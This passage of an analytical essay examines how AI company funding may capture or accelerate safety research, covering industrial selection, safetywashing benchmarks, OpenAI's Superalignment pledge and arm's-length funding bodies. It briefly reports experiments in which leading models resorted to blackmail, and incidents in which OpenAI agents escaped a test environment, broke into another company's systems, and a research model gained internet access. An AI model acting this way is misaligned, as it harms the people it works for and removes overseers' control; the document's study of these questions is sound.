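Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, made a broader argument in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). She argued that the AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from huge amounts of data and computing power, which a few companies controlled, and not from scientific breakthroughs. Anyone who wants to study modern AI therefore depends on those companies, which gives them influence over what universities study and what the public learns. She compared this with the Cold War, when the US military's dominance shaped academic research and dissenters suffered for speaking out.

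Refusing grants would not solve this problem, because a researcher who takes no company money may still need a company's models. This dependence has grown since 2017, when training on human preferences was still cheap to study. Chesterman and Loy write in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI research has moved decisively from universities to private labs, whose work universities find increasingly difficult to reproduce or challenge.

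Whittaker's argument applies best to research on the most advanced models, since much other safety work can be done without a company's permission. The argument explains why companies have power over researchers, but it does not show how they use it.

### How a company can influence honest research

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a company can influence science without committing fraud. Nearly all of its technology examples are about social media, with only a couple about AI.

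The simplest way for a company to capture research is to keep inconvenient findings secret. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on dangers to children in its apps and virtual reality devices. They said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect certain sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions of data would have been to protect children's privacy. An example from AI is Google's break with Timnit Gebru after a dispute over a paper on language models. AI companies have plenty of opportunity to hide research because they test their models before outsiders can.

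A company can also publish mainly good news. Meta has published studies suggesting that Facebook helps people recover from grief, live longer and turn out to vote. These findings may all be true, but they are incomplete. AI companies have similarly publicized what AI could do for crop yields, medical diagnosis and scientific discovery. Selective publication can also make remedies look better. Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts, but it was falling on other platforms at about the same time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no study published by Facebook in which a remedy had failed.

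A study's design can also favor a particular answer. When X, then called Twitter, tested whether fact-checking notes reduced the spread of false posts, its researchers measured sharing only after a note appeared. Most of the sharing had happened by then, so the notes looked more useful than they were. Studies in which people give up social media for a few weeks may miss harms that build up over years.

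Studies involving Meta have also used different statistical standards. Researchers often accept a result only if there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing one at least as strong when no real effect exists. Meta's researchers used a looser limit of 10% in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. A later study by Meta and outside academics found a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform before the 2020 election. After the researchers corrected for the number of effects they had tested, that chance was 7.6%, so they did not count the result as significant, though it would have met the 10% limit. This difference is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because the studies appeared 14 years apart, different people wrote them, and such corrections are good practice.

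Companies can also fund research on other causes of a problem their products contribute to. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) is named for this kind of research, which is accurate, and often excellent, but still misleads people about what matters. Tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos, air pollution and early marriage as causes of lung disease, according to Northeastern University, where Freeborn teaches. Coca-Cola funded research on lack of exercise as a cause of obesity.

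Research backed by social media companies has shifted attention from the design of platforms to their users. A Facebook study argued that users' own choices did more than the company's algorithm to cause polarization. Google, Facebook and Twitter also supported research on labels that discourage people from sharing false stories. An AI company could similarly fund many studies of malicious users and few studies of its own decisions to release models. Malicious users are a real danger, so each study could be worthwhile.

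Finally, a company can make independent research difficult. Most social media companies cut back outsiders' access to data after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. X told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. In one Meta program, academics waited almost two years for data and had published several papers before anyone discovered that many users were missing from it.

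When companies allow access, they can choose who gets it and on what terms. For a large study of the 2020 election, Meta had to approve every experiment its academic partners designed, an arrangement the study's outside observer called "independence by permission". Meta also ran 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study without telling the study's readers. As a result, one published experiment tested a platform with less harmful content than usual.

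This is the closest parallel with AI safety, where developers usually choose who examines their unreleased models and what those examiners see. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want stricter disclosure, legal rights to data and more public funding, but they do not want to end cooperation between companies and universities, since it gives researchers data they could not get otherwise.

### Industrial selection

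A company can bias a field just by choosing whom to fund. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, call this industrial selection and explain it with a computer model, inspired by the history of some dangerous heart drugs. It works roughly as follows:

1. Twenty scientists each choose between two treatments. The better one succeeds 50% of the time and the worse one 45%.
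2. Each scientist tries the treatment that seems better, then updates that belief using the results, including those that colleagues share.
3. The scientists use different methods, so some are more likely than others to get results that favor the worse treatment. None of them cheats or knows whose method is best.
4. A company funds the scientists whose methods favor its product, and the money lets them produce more results.
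5. Scientists enter and leave the field over time, while the company's choices keep adding to the evidence on its side.

The company can stop the scientists from agreeing on the better treatment without changing anyone's method. It succeeds more easily when methods vary more, because it has more to choose from, although philosophers of science usually expect a variety of methods to protect a field from bias. An essay for the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* uses the model to show that funding can corrupt science without corrupting researchers. Conflict-of-interest statements and ethics training miss this problem because they target researchers.

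One weakness of the model is that the company knows in advance whose methods will suit it. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) presents a version with 100 scientists in which the company learns this from experience, becoming more likely to fund scientists again if they produce results it likes. Over 400 rounds, the company could still prevent agreement on the truth, and if methods varied enough, it could move the scientists to the opposite conclusion. But it had to make some choices at random, or it settled too early on scientists who had only looked favorable at first.

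These models show that industrial selection is possible, but not how common it is. A real AI company would know more than the sponsor in the second model, since its staff can read applicants' earlier papers. But real scientists, unlike the scientists in these models, can also criticize each other's methods.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that ten teams study how often conversations with an AI product harm the user. Five teams use automated tests and find harm in 2% of conversations on average. The other five follow real users for several months and find harm in 8%. If each team publishes one paper a year, the average published estimate is 5%.

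A sponsor now funds only the teams with automated tests, and they publish twice as much. There are ten papers with an average of 2% and five with an average of 8%:

(10 × 2% + 5 × 8%) / 15 = 4%

The published average has fallen by a fifth, although no team has changed its method or its findings. Suppose a government agency then offers enough money for five more papers a year. The effect depends on how it chooses the teams:

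| Whom the agency funds | Papers using automated tests | Papers following users | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 5 | 4% |
| The five teams that publish most | 15 | 5 | 3.5% |
| Five teams picked by lottery, on average | 12.5 | 7.5 | 4.25% |
| The five teams without company money | 10 | 10 | 5% |

Rewarding the most productive teams makes the bias worse, because the sponsor's money made them productive. Holman and Bruner found the same in their model, though an agency could reduce the bias by ignoring company-funded work when judging productivity. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto found that random funding helped, and suggest trying lotteries among proposals that have passed a quality check.

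The illustration does not show which method is right, and if the true rate of harm is 2%, the sponsor has moved the average closer to the truth. A careful reader could also look at each method separately and see that neither estimate has changed. The danger is greatest when policymakers count papers or rely on an overall impression of the field.

AI safety also has rival methods, such as studies of people and automated tests. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They broadly agreed that studies of people are valuable, though those with technical backgrounds valued them less. The field still tends to rely on automated tests and simulations. A sponsor could unintentionally reinforce this preference, for example by giving computing credits instead of cash. But the survey does not show that companies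 created it. Studies of people take more time and money, and many researchers had little training in them.

Research on social media also shows some evidence of selection. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals. About half had an author with recent funding, employment or collaboration ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only a fifth of the papers disclosed any tie. The top 10% of authors had 79% of the industry support, measured in years. Papers with ties received about twice as much attention and were less common in research on how platforms themselves work.

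Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. Companies may prefer productive researchers, and papers that use a company's private data may attract attention because the data are new. The study counts ties and does not test whether papers with ties reached conclusions more favorable to the companies.

### Where the tobacco comparison breaks down

Unlike tobacco companies, which denied for decades that their product caused cancer, AI companies publicize dangers of their own products. Anthropic's fellows published experiments in which leading models resorted to blackmail, and Anthropic's chief executive has called for limits on the pace of AI progress.

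AI companies also have different incentives from tobacco companies. No one knew how to make a safe cigarette, so accurate research on smoking could only hurt the industry. An AI company can often fix a fault and sell a better model, which gives it a reason to want accurate research on faults it can fix. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that their comparison with tobacco is imperfect. They note that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that the damage from an algorithm is harder to demonstrate than a smoker's death. They chose tobacco partly because academics who took conflicts of interest in computer science lightly reacted more strongly to the tobacco example.

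Critics can answer that AI companies need a different conclusion than tobacco companies did. An AI company would do well if people believed that AI is dangerous but that the companies can make it safe with enough technical work, so it does not have to persuade anyone that AI is harmless. Abdalla and Abdalla make a similar point about AI ethics, where they think company money favors the idea that social problems have technical solutions.

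If this is right, cigarette filters are a better comparison than the tobacco industry's denial that smoking causes cancer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention filters as a partial remedy whose benefits the industry exaggerated. An AI company could likewise publicize a safeguard that works only some of the time and leave the public too confident in its products. This version of the capture argument is more plausible than the claim that AI companies hide all danger, but it is harder to test, because a company that sincerely wanted to make AI safe would also fund research on safeguards.

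### Distant dangers and present harms

Some critics think the companies' warnings of catastrophe are a distraction. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls talk of human extinction speculative and says that job losses, bias and concentrated computing power need attention now. It quotes Whittaker as saying that AI is "already killing us today" through unemployment and surveillance, among other things. On this view, a company that funds research on a future catastrophe is doing what Coca-Cola did when it funded research on exercise, because good work on one danger makes another look less important.

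One reply is that people can care about both existential risk and current harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this argument in response to a *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of an AI "doomsday". Its author used to be academic director of a Cambridge center that studies existential risk, so he had a professional stake in the question. But an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi gives his view some support. People who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about current harms, according to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026).

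The distraction argument also depends on several causal claims. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then distract from today's problems. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment and the worry about extinction followed. It also notes that companies have shown strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. But it accepts that technology executives could distract from current harms by opposing regulation and promoting self-regulation.

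Research on loss of control has also become harder to dismiss as a distraction from present dangers. *Humanity in the Age of AI* argued in December 2025 that AI systems had not shown the strategic misbehavior that extinction scenarios require. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems, though the incident was far from a catastrophe.

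The critics' argument is stronger for institutions than for individuals. Hoes and Gilardi studied what individuals worry about, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that their experiment leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Money a sponsor spends on one problem can't go to another, even though a person can worry about both. OpenAI does fund some research on present harms. For example, it promised $2 million for work on AI and children, about a quarter of what it gave to The Alignment Project.

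## The case that sponsored research helps companies race

Some people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe object even to honest research on important problems, because they think it helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. Joe Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to superhuman AI development, made this objection in 2025 in *Several promising software engineers have asked me*. He argues that much safety research also makes models more useful, and that companies often put it straight into their products. It also "excuses continued scaling", because a company that studies the dangers looks responsible while it builds ever more powerful models, and it keeps building them even when it fails to find a way to make them safe.

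In a blog post read on the SSC Podcast, Scott Alexander imagined climate activists and fossil fuel companies as a single community whose members went to the same parties, and where Greta Thunberg might eventually become a coal baron. He thought AI safety worked much like this. He supposed that people at AI companies would rather be compared to aircraft makers, who both build planes and keep them from crashing. But many people in AI safety believe that nobody yet knows how to prevent an AI disaster.

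*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why speed itself is a problem. Researchers use today's models in their safety work, and if companies replace models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to learn from each one. Suppose they make 10 units of progress on safety a year. If a project adds 3 units but brings the next generation of models forward by six months, they lose 5 units of progress and end up 2 units behind. If it brought the models forward by only one month, they would end up about 2 units ahead. The objection can therefore hold even when safety research is useful, as long as the research speeds up development enough to outweigh its benefits.

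Slowing down can also add to the danger from AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) presents a model in which some of the danger builds up every month that people use an AI system, because each month brings new chances of misuse. Slower progress adds to this danger by spreading the same advances over more months. In the model, a company can also take computing power for safety research from its customers instead of from its capability research. New capabilities then arrive on the same dates as before, but people know more about safety by then.

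### The case for staying close to development

Rogero also sets out the arguments for working at an AI company, most of which also apply to sponsored researchers. Companies have the most advanced models and many talented researchers. People inside can warn the public if they see something alarming, and they may be able to influence the company. If they refuse the job, someone who cares less about safety may take it. Some defenders add that worried researchers cannot stop AI by staying away, because many engineers who don't share their fears would keep building it.

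Rogero gives Anthropic and Google DeepMind credit for landmark safety research, but he doubts that one more researcher would change much. He expects companies to keep their most sensitive information for senior staff. Whistleblowers usually get only one chance, so they may wait too long for evidence that would convince outsiders. As for influence, he notes that many of the safety-focused people at OpenAI left, some because they weren't getting enough support.

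This reply also weakens Rogero's own case, since if hiring one more researcher can't change a company, losing one won't slow it down much either. He answers that the researcher could do more good elsewhere, especially in policy. That is a good reason to turn down a job, but a weaker reason to turn down a grant, because an AI company is unlikely to spend the money it saves on a campaign to halt AI.

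The people who make the race objection still support some technical research. PauseAI US, which lobbies Congress for a treaty to halt development of the most advanced AI, cautiously supports some technical safety work, but it refuses to work with AI companies because it thinks they too easily capture the people who do. Rogero recommends jobs at METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, all of which have worked with AI companies. The objection is therefore strongest against fellowships in which a company's staff supervise the work, and weakest against a grant to a mathematician who never deals with the company.

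### How human feedback became a commercial method

The best example of safety research that also sped up the race is training on human preferences, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tested on simulated robots and video games in 2017. OpenAI later applied it to language models. A model that has only learned to predict internet text will continue whatever a user types, so it may respond to a question with more questions. To make InstructGPT, which was released in January 2022, OpenAI first trained a model to imitate good responses that people had written. It then applied the 2017 method, but people ranked the model's responses instead of comparing video clips.

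OpenAI found that people preferred the responses of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI then used much the same method for ChatGPT. Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 experiments, helped develop InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, according to BTW Media's *OpenAI created a team to control ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

A method for getting AI systems to do what people want helped turn language models into a popular product, and other companies hurried to compete with it. It is hard to say how much time the method saved them. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, and they could have achieved part of this without the method, by training models to imitate good responses. Most of the researchers were company employees, so this history is better evidence about in-house and joint research than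 about grants to outsiders.

A more recent example from sponsored research is the jailbreak defense by one of Anthropic's fellows, which helped Anthropic deploy its more dangerous models. The work helped Anthropic race if the company would otherwise have held those models back, but only made the public safer if it would have released them anyway with weaker safeguards. Nobody outside Anthropic can be sure which is true. The question hardly arises for much of what The Alignment Project funds, such as complexity theory, because the results are far from being used in any product.

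### The *Safetywashing* study and its successors

Safetywashing means presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated how easily this can happen with benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Many of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They wanted to know whether a model could get a better safety score just by being more capable, and they tested this as follows:

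1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense.
2. They rescaled each test so that its average was 0 and its scores were equally spread out. This stopped any one test from dominating.
3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. Each model's weighted total became its capability score. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results.
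4. They ranked the models by capability score and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. If no models tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite rankings give −100%.

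The table shows some of the results. Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer, and they counted correlations below 40% as low.

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Material for experiments on scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
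| Giving responses people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. On some of the others, more capable models were less safe. The choice of measure also mattered a great deal. For example, one common test of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had only 20.1%.

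These results support the claim that safety research can make development look responsible. A company can train a larger model, get a better score on a test like TruthfulQA, and advertise this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind reported results from a bias test as a measure of safety, although the version it used mostly tracks capability. They blame safetywashing on companies' public relations, researchers who describe their work as safety to win grants, and a habit of counting anything by a famous safety researcher as safety research. They did not measure how common any of these is.

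The results are much weaker evidence on whether safety research speeds up the race. More capable models get better safety scores, but this doesn't show that safety work makes models more capable. A high correlation may instead mean that a problem will shrink as companies improve their models for other reasons, in which case a sponsor would do better to fund work on a different problem.

The models in the study are now old, but researchers have found similar problems in newer ones. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed 48 of them. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability than to scores on other tests of the same subject. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behavior. The findings held for models released before and after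 October 2024.

One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is meant to measure bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks which one is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A sexist model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely correlated with scores on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests, yet it is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

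Tests of behavior give different results. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models were to behave dangerously and found that more capable models were barely safer (a correlation of about 0.10). *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one, a model reads records of what agents did and says whether each is unsafe. Models with more general knowledge judged the records more accurately overall (a correlation of 0.71) but were little better at recognizing the harmless ones (0.16). A program that labeled everything unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models on the benchmark's main score. Two kinds of safety also seemed to conflict when the researchers compared seven models (−0.64), but the conflict disappeared when they compared 18 (0.02).

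*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a safety fund that would pay only for projects with a low correlation with capability, as measured by the method in *Safetywashing*. This rule would discourage the crudest relabeling of capabilities research as safety research, but it would be a poor guide to which projects speed up the race. The method compares the scores of finished models, while a funder needs to know what companies could do with a project's results. A project to reduce sycophancy would easily qualify, even though it could also make a chatbot more useful and easier to sell.

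### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, so it was about as well placed as a safety team could be to influence a company from inside.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing sources familiar with the team, that the team never received the promised computing power. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the team's total computing budget never came close to 20%. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked about the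 report.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and folded its work into the company's other research, as Goldman (2024) reported. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By late August, at least eight more researchers had left, including the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024).

The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI already had and ran for four years, so OpenAI could in theory have fallen behind at first and caught up later. But it closed the team after ten months. During those months it launched its $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants for outside researchers. A company can therefore sponsor safety research while denying its own safety team what it promised. Grants cost a company only money, while a safety team wants chips that the company could use to train or sell its next model.

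This is strong evidence that insiders cannot change a company's priorities, at least at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. It is weaker evidence that companies ignore safety findings, because the reported dispute was about resources and none of these reports describes a finding that should have made OpenAI stop.

### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests more broadly whether companies do what they promise. It examines the voluntary agreement that seven companies made with the White House in July 2023 and that nine more joined later. The paper divides the agreement's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses and whether it reported the models' limitations. Two researchers independently scored each company, using only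 what it had published by the end of 2024, and settled disagreements with their colleagues.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, then Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the internal parameters that a thief could use to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this. The study gives the average on weight security as 17% in its summary but 22.9% in its detailed results.

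These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that protects its weights well but has good reason to keep the details secret could score too low. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-made sound and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. Companies also got credit for helpful steps even when they did something contradictory. OpenAI therefore got the point for advancing safety research even though the study covered the year it dissolved its Superalignment team, but it lost the point for empowering its trust and safety teams.

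The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Cooperation on safety may have helped them, and the Forum has published guidance on meeting such commitments. But its members include the biggest developers, which have more staff to write reports and came under more political pressure. The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the agreement. It does suggest that the leading companies did at least some of what they promised the White House.

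### What has made companies change

The Virology Capabilities Test is an example of outside research that companies can use. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed it with money from the industry's AI Safety Fund. The test has 322 questions, many with photographs or microscope images, about what to do when an experiment with a virus goes wrong. A model that does well might help someone without this practical knowledge make a biological weapon. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*.

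Research was clearly the cause here, since the test did not exist before the grant. But the Forum doesn't name any model that companies delayed or any safeguard they added because of the results. Rogero also warns that companies can use tests of dangerous abilities as targets for improving their models. That risk seems small in this case, because few customers need help with viruses and companies would face serious trouble if a model helped cause an outbreak.

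A written test also cannot show whether a beginner would succeed in a real laboratory. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, are paying for a study of this. Some participants will attempt a laboratory procedure with help from a leading AI model, and the others will attempt it with only the internet. If the model makes a large difference, companies will find it harder to dismiss high scores on the virology test. Independent advisers will review the results and decide whether and when to release them.

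Incidents have had more visible effects than research. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The timing suggests that the break-in contributed to the decision. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

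The September incident also led to more lasting changes, which OpenAI described in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power and aviation used safety cases long before AI companies did. AI safety researchers had already spent several years adapting them, so some of the methods OpenAI adopted after the incident came from earlier research.

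These pauses show that a company will sometimes slow down, which contradicts the simplest version of the race objection. But they were short, and OpenAI took them only after its models had got out of control. The objectors fear a first serious accident that nobody can undo, so they want companies to stop when research predicts a danger, before any incident has confirmed it. None of the changes described here meets that standard.

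## The case for taking company money at arm's length

Some people accept much of the argument about capture but would still take the companies' money. They want an independent body between the company and the researchers, so that the company can't choose the projects, withdraw its money after an unwelcome result, or keep that result from the public. This arrangement would address concerns about capture better than concerns about a race, because a company can build a useful finding into its products no matter who chose the project.

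Five questions test whether an arrangement keeps a company at that distance:

1. Who selects the work? If the company does, it can shape the field by industrial selection.
2. Who owns the results? Whoever controls the data and the final report can delay or bury them.
3. Has the company committed the money in advance? If it pays year by year, researchers know that an embarrassing paper could cost them their funding.
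4. Does any one funder dominate? An organization can lose a tenth of its budget and carry on, but it cannot easily offend someone who pays for most of it.
5. Does everyone disclose conflicts of interest? Disclosure does not remove a conflict, but readers can allow for one they know about.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, a Boston nonprofit, has studied air pollution with money from the US government and vehicle makers since 1980. In 1977, the Clean Air Act had begun to require the makers to test how their vehicles' exhaust affected people's health. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022), Dan Greenbaum, then the institute's president, wrote that the makers' bad relations with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had led to "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. The head of the EPA and the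 companies' chief executives decided that there had to be a better way. Each side provides half of the institute's core funds (Heierbacher, 2010, *Health Effects Institute (United States)*).

The sponsors have little say over individual studies. They must agree on the members of the board, but the board appoints two committees of scientists without the sponsors' approval. One committee chooses studies by competition and the other reviews the finished work, so nobody judges a study they chose. Sponsors can suggest priorities when the institute draws up its five-year plan.

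Researchers are free to publish in journals, but they must also give the institute a full report of every analysis they ran. The institute publishes the report with the reviewers' commentary, whether or not the study found harm. This makes it hard to publish only favorable results, as critics accuse social media companies of doing.

The Health Effects Institute's funding runs in five-year cycles. For example, the EPA awarded it $25 million for 2015–2020, according to the EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). A sponsor that disliked a finding could refuse to renew, but might have to wait years to do so.

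The regulator and the companies it regulates each pay for so much of the institute's work that it could hardly survive without either. That would normally be a bad sign, but it seems to work here because the two usually want different things, and neither would let the other dictate the results. The government would be a poor counterweight if it also wanted weaker pollution rules. The institute discloses who funds it. It also takes no policy positions, because its board worried that people would read later findings as a defense of earlier positions.

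By 2022 the institute had produced nearly 400 studies, reanalyses and reviews. Its hardest test came after two studies, one of them Harvard's Six Cities study, linked fine particles in the air to earlier death. The EPA, industry and Congress called for a reanalysis, and the institute gave an independent team access to all the data. The team largely confirmed the original findings, a result that was presumably unwelcome to the vehicle makers. More recently, according to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025*, a team led from Oregon State University found that national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably reduced adverse birth outcomes, which is evidence in favor of regulating the sponsors' own products.

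The Health Effects Institute says in *Energy Research Program* (2025) that its research has played a prominent part in setting US air quality standards. The EPA also praises the work, but it is a sponsor, so neither is a neutral judge. The reanalysis is better evidence of independence, since the institute could not have known in advance which side the result would help.

An early review showed that the institute was slow. *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the institute had 49 projects under way at an estimated cost of $15 million and had completed only four. Studies of human health take time, but AI companies release new models every few months, so a similar institute for AI would often be reporting on models that nobody used any more.

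Anyone can buy a car and measure its emissions, but an AI institute would need both money and the right to access unreleased models.

### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

In 2019 Amazon and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) started a research program on fairness in AI. Each planned to contribute about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). In its first call for proposals, NSF (2019) offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects on subjects such as detecting bias, explaining an AI system's decisions, and proving that some definitions of fairness contradict each other. NSF alone chose which projects to fund, using its usual review process.

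AIwire (2019) reported that NSF's promise about selection had done little to reassure skeptics, who worried about the influence of Facebook and Google as well as Amazon. One critic, the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler (2019), objected in *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* to companies' power "to frame research on how their systems impact society". He wanted governments to pay for such research and to make companies share enough data for outsiders to hold them accountable.

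Critics also objected that Amazon would have some power after NSF had chosen the winners. Amazon might pay its share through its own agreements with the winners, according to VentureBeat's *Will Amazon’s cosponsored NSF solicitation help or warp AI research?*. Before signing, it could review a project's budget, negotiate terms and offer its own researchers as advisers. So although Amazon could not select projects, its half of the money was not fully committed in advance, and it could ask for conditions on the work. The critics were writing days after the announcement, before NSF had made any awards, so their objection is not evidence that Amazon used these powers.

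The call for proposals favored the sponsor's interests. It said that the projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems" and that each team's leader should have expertise in computer science. A sociologist who suspected that courts should not use AI systems at all would have struggled to fit in. Grantees also had to attend two meetings a year, one of them in Seattle, where Amazon is based.

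NSF had a reasonable defense of working with industry. It argued that this makes research more relevant to real systems (NSF 2021), and it expected companies to apply the results quickly (*Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*). People treated unfairly by a company's software benefit when the company fixes it.

The program did only moderately well on disclosure. Amazon's name was in the program's title, but NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* says that the published award budgets include only NSF's share, so a reader who looked up a project would know that Amazon had helped pay for it but not how much it had contributed.

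The program paid for roughly twice as much research as NSF's money could have alone. According to Amazon Science, NSF chose 13 projects in 2022, whose aims included making speech recognition accessible to more people. This could help people whom voice assistants often misunderstand, and it is also useful to Amazon, which sells Alexa. But the number of awards is weaker evidence of success than the Health Effects Institute's findings.

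The two programs split their costs in much the same way, but vehicle makers and the EPA had opposing interests in the results, while Amazon and NSF both wanted the public to trust AI. A government partner protects research best when it has a reason to want unfavorable findings. The UK's Alignment Project, which is run by a government institute but lets funders score applications, also depends on the government having such a reason.

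### Which nonprofits accept company money

Recipients can also keep their distance by choosing whose money to take. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It now also refuses gifts made or directed by employees of the leading companies, a rule it repeats to potential donors in *Why donate?*

METR used to be less strict about donations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes’s quick takes* that it was open to gifts from companies' employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026, METR told Transformer for *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that it refused money from company executives and from people it worked with on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it was usually stricter than this.

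Such rules are expensive. Barnes explained that METR competes with AI companies for researchers, and that a lack of money limits whom it can hire. METR also accepts free use of the companies' models because it could not do much of its work without them, so it still depends on the companies' goodwill, though not on their money.

Epoch AI, which publishes data on trends in AI, does paid work for AI companies. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Before accepting a project, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It tries to charge at least as much as a commercial consultant, so that donors' money does not subsidize a company, and promises to disclose sponsorship and agreements about data. It also discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and chip companies, which gives it a small stake in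 the industry's success.

Epoch could lose any one of its AI company clients more easily than it could lose Coefficient Giving, its main philanthropic funder. Coefficient has provided about $47.8 million, or 96%, of the roughly $50.1 million in donations that Epoch lists with a sum. These figures leave out gifts under $70,000, a gift of undisclosed size from Schmidt Sciences, and everything Epoch earns from paid work, so Coefficient's share of the whole budget is lower. A policy that covers only company money would miss Epoch's dependence on Coefficient.

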